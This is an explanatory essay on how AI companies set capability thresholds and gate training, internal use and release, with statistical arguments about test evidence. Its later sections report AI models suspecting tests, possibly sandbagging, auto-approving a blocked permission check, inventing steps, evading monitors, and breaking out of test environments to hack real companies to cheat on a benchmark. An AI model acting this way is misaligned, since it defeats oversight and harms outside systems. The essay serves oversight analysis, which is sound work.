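Suppose each try is independent and the model's true success rate is *p*. The chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with those failures, set that chance to 5%:

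(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

If a model fails a task in all 50 tries, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 5.8% per try. An attacker will often try more than once. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − (1 − 0.058)^20, or about 70%. To bring the upper bound on that chance below 5%, the testers would need about 1,170 failures and no success. They could run that many tries of a quick automated test, but not of an exercise that takes a team of specialists several days.

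The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent and that the testers used the model as well as an attacker would. If they used the same poor prompt all 50 times, they learned little about what the model would do with a better one.

Companies therefore usually rule out a danger indirectly, by giving the model an easier task that it would have to manage before it could do the dangerous one. If it cannot correct errors in a routine written laboratory procedure, it is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through building a weapon. This method works well while models are weak.

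The method stops working once the tests are saturated, meaning that models pass nearly all the easier tasks. Passing them does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the dangerous task is harder. But the company no longer has evidence that the model is safe, so it has to devise harder tests or rely on people's judgment. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking the wrong question when it assessed an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The results were consistent with a model that could not replace a fairly junior engineer, but he wanted to know whether they were also consistent with one that could.

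When a company cannot rule out a danger, it can choose to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons described at level 3, so it released the model with level 3 safeguards.

The reason for such caution is that unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate users, while the lack of needed safeguards could contribute to thousands of deaths. If leaving out needed safeguards were 1,000 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, and the safeguards worked, they would be worth having whenever the chance of danger was above one in 1,000.

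This reasoning is easiest to act on when the safeguards already exist. At OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, the company would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The more burdensome the response, the more reason a company has to ask for proof of danger instead of proof of safety. Two of Anthropic's findings from 2026 concern thresholds that require these more demanding responses.

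### Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

In early February 2026, Anthropic's policy still had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a capability threshold. One test measured how much the model could speed up a program. The threshold for the task was a 100-fold speedup, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold.

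Most of these tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. On 10 February, Anthropic said it had determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "that are more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research and development of any kind. The survey of those 16 people therefore supported a conclusion about the company's whole range of models, as well as the finding on Opus 4.6.

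Staff opinion has some value here, because people who work with a model every day see it lose track of a project or misjudge a result, which a short test may never reveal. But even if all 16 had answered no and had been a random sample, the method used above would allow for up to 17% of their colleagues to disagree. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but the respondents would still work for the company that wanted to release the model.

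In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. He wrote in an earlier part of the review that the formal tests no longer revealed much, though he considered every other company's system worse.

As a precaution, Anthropic had promised when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 together with the determination. The report covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered, so a mistaken finding would have done less harm than it otherwise might.

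Anthropic's current threshold, replacing all its research staff or doubling the speed of AI progress, is higher, which for a while made findings easier to reach. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 well below the level of its human engineers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that. Anthropic later found Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers.

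By November, the second half of the threshold was in dispute. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless found that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR's estimate does not rule out a doubling. Anthropic's best defence is its decision in April to measure the pace of AI progress rather than the productivity of its researchers.

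### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It had reworded that threshold on 26 May 2026, saying the new version matched the danger better.

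Anthropic became less sure of its findings over the year. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, and kept the existing biological safeguards on the public version.

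The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came largely from exercises with experts. Some worked on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and others on one involving rare-earth elements. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, some results suggest that the model reached the threshold and others suggest that it did not.

Mythos 5.2 saved experts a great deal of time. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth exercise said the same. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

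However, the plans were not very good, and no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Anthropic described these failures of judgment as "subtle yet pervasive". It concluded that the model was highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and at telling which technical details mattered. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed CB-2.

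The finding fits the evidence. A team that needs a world-class specialist needs that person's judgment most, and the model was weakest at judgment, so the low feasibility scores are more relevant to CB-2 than the days saved. But the scores are not conclusive, because the teams also reported significant problems with the software around the model, and better tools might have produced better plans.

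Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had made the difference. But he wanted Anthropic to say what kind of higher number would have led to the opposite finding. He also expected someone to eventually find a way around these models' weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in what they can do, and he was not convinced that this kind of testing would reveal the jump beforehand.

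Anthropic could answer the first doubt by announcing a deciding score shortly before each round of tests. The second doubt is harder to answer, because an exercise shows only what a few teams achieved with the tools they had at the time.

Relying on experts also makes these tests slow to run and hard to repeat. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the finding on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depended heavily on such exercises. To the reviewers' knowledge, the last automated test the company had introduced for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task in May 2026. Automated tests would let Anthropic check every new version, though they too would become saturated in time.

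*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* starts from Anthropic's decision to add protections to Mythos 5 even though the company judged the model below CB-2. The essay proposes warning levels between the two biology thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. Anthropic's measurements would suit this fairly well, because a model that saves an expert team 15 days has removed some obstacles, even if it has not replaced the expert.

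### When a model suspects a test

All of these findings assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a reason to doubt this. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that suspects a test may still act normally, so the figure does not show that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. But it does make good behaviour much harder to interpret, because an alignment evaluation cannot distinguish a model that is safe everywhere from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

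In capability tests, the danger is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A model that cannot do a task and a model that is hiding the ability will both fail all 50 attempts. The upper bound of 5.8% is then uninformative, because a single decision to hold back could explain every failure. Successes are still informative if the model has not cheated or seen the answers, because it cannot fake an ability it lacks. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens findings that it is below a threshold much more than findings that it is above one.

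OpenAI's framework gives two responses to sandbagging, both of which depend on the company detecting it first. The company is to test the model in a way that overcomes the sandbagging or, if it can't, use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored with full effort.

Testers can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works. The institute found that this method is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. If a later model mentions tests in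 only 20% of cases, testers cannot tell from that number alone whether it suspects tests less often or has stopped writing its suspicions down.

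## Gates on training, testing and internal use

Companies do most of their formal testing shortly before a release, but a model can cause serious harm before any customer has used it. For example, someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests and run it without the company's classifiers and monitors. Google DeepMind therefore uses a scale from the research institute RAND to recommend a security level for each of its critical levels. For models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For a model that can automate a whole team of AI researchers, it recommends level 4, because a thief with enough computing power might soon use it to build far more capable models.

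A model can also do damage by itself during training and testing. Much of its later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code, so the model has real tools. Developers confine it to a sandbox, but a model that is good at finding flaws in software may find one in the sandbox.

Once staff start using the model, it gains access to the company's code and research. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI reflects the worry, specific to AI companies, that a model in heavy internal use could interfere with the training of later models and with the evidence about their safety. A gate on release does not address any of these dangers.

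### What the frameworks require

On paper, OpenAI has the strictest rules on development. A model rated High needs security controls while OpenAI develops it. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three tracked categories, its framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The literal wording ends the halt once OpenAI has written the standard, even if the model does not yet meet it. A separate clause closes much of this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. But OpenAI judges what is sufficient, and the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this omission at the time.

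Below the Critical level, OpenAI's rules for internal use are uneven. A High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". To meet this requirement, OpenAI could argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch harmful actions, or that it has no channel through which to do harm. A High rating in AI self-improvement requires only security controls, even though OpenAI's researchers would make heavy use of a model that speeds up AI research. The framework lists a broader response, requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for highly rated models that can also carry out long tasks without direction, but it belongs to a research category whose rules OpenAI was still developing.

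Google DeepMind sets different conditions for release, internal use and further development. If a model reaches a critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, the company requires safeguards on its use only before external release. At the AI research levels and the tracked level for stealth, it also requires them for "high-risk internal deployment", meaning use by Google employees that could enable severe harm, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. Under the framework, these safeguards apply to deployment, "not further development".

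Further development requires adequate protection of the weights. Google DeepMind can meet this condition by reaching the recommended security level or by judging its existing security good enough, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. An assessment of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described it as an improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

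The previous version, from September 2025, required safety case reviews for large-scale internal rollouts at certain levels, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Basing the rule on the kind of use is better, because a small team could do great damage with a model that rewrites the company's security systems. However, Google DeepMind schedules its full assessment before the first external release. The company also assesses risk at various points in development "as appropriate", and an earlier model may reach an alert threshold, which would give some warning. But no rule requires a full assessment before staff start using a new model, so they could use it for months before anyone establishes that the conditions for internal use apply.

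Anthropic relies mainly on disclosure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's earlier promise to pause development if its protections fell behind. Under the present policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models it has already publicly analysed. Its next Risk Report must cover such models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must also explain how the company decided to use them internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

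The 30 days start at the determination, when staff may already have been using the model for some time. If Anthropic took two months to make the determination, the public might not learn of the risk until three months after internal use began. Having to explain a decision later may discourage recklessness, but the model can keep running in the meantime.

### Checks before staff get a new model

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. It used to let staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities had grown very quickly in training, Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment check. Until the check was complete, only a small testing group could use the model, and the model was unavailable in tools such as Claude Code, where it could have acted on the company's systems.

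Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They also tested a version whose internal activity they had altered to suppress its awareness of being tested. Research leaders reviewed the results before giving access to more staff.

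The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and sometimes invented steps it had not carried out.

The check missed the worst behaviour. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. Some versions tried to get around restrictions that kept them from completing a task. In one case, Anthropic's software blocked the model from starting a helper program without permission checks, so the model wrote a script that approved the helper's requests automatically. Anthropic admitted that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first let staff use the model.

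Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day of testing. Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. At those rates, testers would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one attempt to get around restrictions, and about 1.5 million for one clearly dishonest act, by the same arithmetic as for the 50 failed tries. The outputs would also have to resemble real work, and Anthropic found it difficult to imitate in automated tests the long sessions in which the worst incidents occurred. It planned to repeat the check for later models, with trial runs beforehand and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

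OpenAI now has a similar gate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then go through a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored all its work that involved tools, and sent alerts to people who could stop it. The card's section on internal deployment does not state what evaluation result would have blocked staff from using Astra. The restricted period is still useful because OpenAI can look for rare behaviour in real work while fewer people depend on the model.

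### Models that entered real systems during tests

OpenAI introduced these rules after its own models broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May and June 2026, when the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, OpenAI had given the models no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, but they obtained both by exploiting a shared service that supplied software packages.

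One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded when the service failed in early July had not learned how significant it was. They had the service rebuilt, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July, the models had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

Agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents got stuck on these and started looking for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) did not name. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

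An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. Most already had the hidden answers but believed the grader would also check how they had found them. The grader did not check this, so their continued attacks gained them nothing. Some agents recognised the attacks were wrong and refused to join, while others continued after another agent supposedly authorised them.

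OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to turn off refusals, which would hide an ability, but not to turn off monitoring, which need not interfere with the model's work. OpenAI's monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

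After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned*.

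Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that these models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the connection open. The models therefore did not have to break out of a sandbox. By September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case, which Paganini traced to the same cause in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (2026).

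Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes runs that may have had no route to the internet, so Claude may attack real systems more often than that when it can reach them. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic partly blamed the faulty connection but also identified two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

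The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for a cybersecurity test and recorded 19 actions that it had not authorized. Mythos 5 took most of them, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included attempts to create false identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

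Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume, and under what restrictions. It also paused some training for two weeks. In late August, it was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

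OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small piece of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems to investigate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

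This rule is closer to a binding gate than anything in OpenAI's 2025 framework, because work stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. It would also have been fast enough in July, when the agents first accessed Hugging Face's servers three days after restoring their means of communication. More capable models may leave less time, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the work automatically.

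The company is also training models with new graders that reward them for recognising an impossible task and stopping or asking for help, as the agents stuck on ExploitGym should have done.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own while it strengthened its defences. It also gave METR eight weeks to investigate the incidents independently, with access to more transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Pausing outside tests reduces one danger but leaves the company with less independent evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

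### Forecasting from smaller models

OpenAI's decision to do smaller runs before its largest one resembles the earliest gate in the 2023 proposal, where a developer forecasts a model's capabilities before training it. OpenAI's framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, and it bases decisions about whether to test a model partway through development on forecasts.

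An invented example shows why such forecasts are difficult. Suppose that a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. If the model has a chance *p* of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack is *p*^20:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
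| 95% | 36% |

If a model succeeds at each step of a 20-step attack 70% of the time, testers who give it 100 tries at the whole attack will most likely see no success. The ability then seems to appear suddenly in a larger model, although performance on each step has improved gradually. Testers can forecast better by measuring each step separately and projecting the results forward, but small errors still matter. If they predict 90% per step and the larger model reaches 95%, it will complete the attack about three times as often as they expected.

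Behaviour is even harder to forecast, because it depends on what training happens to reward. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size would have been little help in predicting this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and communicate without permission had become more common as the run went on. A forecast made before the run could easily have missed this. Regular checks during the run, which Shevlane and colleagues had also proposed, would have been more likely to catch it.

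A smaller training run is still a useful test of the tasks and graders. If a model learns to cheat during it, the company has good reason to change them before a much larger run.

### Whether early gates are worth the cost

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are strong evidence for gates before release, because both involved research models that the companies never intended to sell. A gate on release would not have applied to them.

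Early gates are expensive, however. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It has also reported great costs and delays from rebuilding its research environments. Stopping everything would also delay safety research, which needs access to the same models. OpenAI partly avoided this by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

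A half-trained model is also difficult to judge because its abilities and behaviour are still changing. A good result may be out of date within weeks, and a bad one may only mean that alignment training is unfinished. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times in response to bad behaviour and considered the final version greatly improved. It could not have made these corrections if it had abandoned the model after the first bad result.

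After a bad result, a company can keep training the model in isolation, where it may improve, while withholding it from staff. Delaying internal use causes fairly little disruption. Anthropic ran its 24-hour check about six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, so even a week of testing would have taken up only a small part of that period.

Another advantage of isolation and monitoring is that a company can require them for every frontier training run and test without first deciding how dangerous the model is. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for doing so, since OpenAI left its monitors off a model whose abilities it had underestimated. The case also makes Google DeepMind's exemption for further development hard to defend, because OpenAI's models first reached the internet during training. Google DeepMind's security requirements may cover some of this danger, but making containment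 and monitoring explicit conditions of training would be safer.

The sandbox has to contain the model even when the monitors miss something. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

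## The gate on public release

When a company finds that a model has reached a capability threshold, it usually has to explain why safeguards make a release safe enough, but the finding seldom prevents release permanently. The decision then depends on residual risk, and each of the three companies has its own documents for assessing it.

### OpenAI's Safeguards Report

Under OpenAI's framework, a Capabilities Report describes what a model can do. If the Safety Advisory Group concludes from it that the model has High capability, the group also needs a Safeguards Report before it can recommend release. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. It also gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, estimates the residual risk, and notes any weaknesses in the information. Staff also choose how to measure each safeguard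 and what score it must reach.

The case that a model is safe from misuse can rest on three claims. The first is that users cannot get dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass its safeguards). The second is that OpenAI would catch people who do get help before they could cause harm on an unacceptable scale. The third is that the people with access would not misuse the model. For each plausible known route to severe harm, at least one of these claims has to hold.

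The advisory group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, taking into account what rivals' models already make possible. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions, such as narrower access. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

Before OpenAI adopted this process, its release limit applied to a model's score with safeguards, so it could already release a very capable model if safeguards brought that score down to "medium". The change was therefore smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium".

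OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every dangerous question will score close to zero, but the score doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to get past the refusals. Testing each safeguard separately can show how long that would take.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind writes a residual risk assessment for any model that reaches a tracked or critical level. The assessment may consider, among other things, how well the safeguards resist attack, how likely misuse is, and how many people will have access. For a model at a critical level, the company must add a safety case. An internal governance body must find the residual risk acceptable before release.

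The assessment may also consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and a low rate can justify weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for common kinds of misuse, but a record with no attacks is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If attacks occurred at random, averaging 1.5 a year, the chance of seeing none in two years would be e^(−3), or about 5%, so two years without an attack cannot rule out a lower rate, such as one a year.

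Google DeepMind's exemption for releases to a few trusted testers also depends on the governance body, which must find that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level. The company makes this assumption instead of testing the model. This is a sound way to get early feedback from outsiders if access stays within the group. The framework doesn't specify how many testers count as a small number.

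It makes another exception for open releases, in which anyone can download the weights. Google DeepMind may waive its recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of such a release outweigh the risks. The company could not undo the release. Once other people have copies, it cannot monitor their use or stop them from removing the safeguards.

### Anthropic's system cards and Risk Reports

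Anthropic spreads its reasoning over several kinds of document:

| Document | When Anthropic publishes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | With a new model | That model's tests and safeguards |
| Off-cycle analysis | When it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | How the new model changes earlier conclusions about risk |
| Risk Report | Every three to six months | All public models and some internal ones, as of a date up to 30 days before publication |

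Some internal models also need an off-cycle analysis. Many releases need no new analysis. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

Anthropic's current policy requires a Risk Report to cover each threat model, the evidence about each AI model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. The company must state that risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and report any noteworthy case in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report.

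Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each model, so these reports cannot serve as the gate on a particular release. It published its second report on 14 August 2026, and the next is due by mid-February 2027. A report may leave out models released in the 30 days before its publication, so the public could use such a model for up to seven months before a Risk Report has to cover it. Until then, the argument for the release rests on the system card and any off-cycle analysis.

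The August report also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic had not put Model 2 through its full set of pre-release tests, so this is a poor example of a gate stopping a release.

### The argument for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made the fullest public safeguards argument in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary protections only if it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the danger thresholds. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as having crossed one, apply the level 3 protections (ASL-3), and confirm that the model did not need stronger ones.

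According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company was still working out whether Claude Opus 4 needed those protections when it released the model. The uncertainty was about chemical and biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could release it before settling the question because it had decided after Sonnet 3.7 to prepare the protections early.

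In Anthropic's threat model, a person with a basic scientific education would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer would not help such a person much, so the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question in a field.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that scan requests and answers in real time and block those that could help with a weapon. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses and generated examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. More powerful classifiers later checked for jailbreaks that the first ones had missed. Anthropic also paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.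 Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would make them slow to copy out, giving the company a better chance of noticing a theft.

### How strong the evidence was

The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others might interpret the standard more strictly, for example as covering unlikely paths too. It also said that nobody could confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe.

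The best evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50.

However, the challenge tested earlier classifiers, and it covered chemical weapons instead of biological ones. The classifiers that Anthropic was about to deploy were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to beat. To check, the company ran them on a collection of known attacks. They blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an older system in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of attempts. This result is reassuring about known methods but is weaker evidence about new ones.

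Anthropic also argued that jailbroken answers are less useful. In the challenge, they scored an average of 4.8 points for detail across the eight questions, while an unguarded model's answers scored 7.0. But participants could move on as soon as an answer passed, and Anthropic conceded that this probably explained much of the gap. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher.

Another part of the case was how quickly Anthropic could repair its safeguards. It took half of its data on past attacks, generated variations and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the other half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the new classifier also blocked more harmless questions, 21.5% instead of 17.9% on one set of difficult science questions. Training it took less than an hour, though deploying a new classifier could take days.

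From all this, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A simple calculation shows what that would mean for an attacker who could use each jailbreak as soon as it appeared:

- Someone who needs help on 30 separate days would need about 150 days if a jailbreak is available one day in five, or 300 days if it is one day in ten.
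- Someone who needs only one day of help would wait five to ten days on average.

The safeguards would thus seriously obstruct a long project but barely delay a short one. Anthropic admitted that its protection was weaker against threats that need little guidance, but considered those threats less likely. The argument for releasing Opus 4 therefore depended as much on how novices build weapons as on how well the classifiers worked. The argument still gives good reason to think that misuse had become much harder than when anyone could find a universal jailbreak online.

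### A route that the argument missed

The safeguards report covered seven ways an attacker might get help, including black-market jailbreaks, stolen weights and abuse of a customer's exemption. None involved the contractors AI companies pay to talk to models and rate their answers.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any of these contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the August Risk Report. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but often not well enough to stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

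Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 that had no such explanation and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Even so, it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and said that, having found this gap, it considers other unknown gaps more likely.

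The classifiers may have worked as well as Anthropic claimed wherever they were switched on. The failure was in the list of routes to the model, and more hours spent attacking the classifiers would not have revealed it. A safeguards argument also needs a complete list of the groups that can reach the model and the protections that apply to each.

### What replaced the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had seven criteria for deployment, including layered defences, tests by people trying to break them, and quick repair of flaws. Since February 2026, the company has instead promised to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. It would extend these protections to a wider range of uses for models that reach the higher biology threshold.

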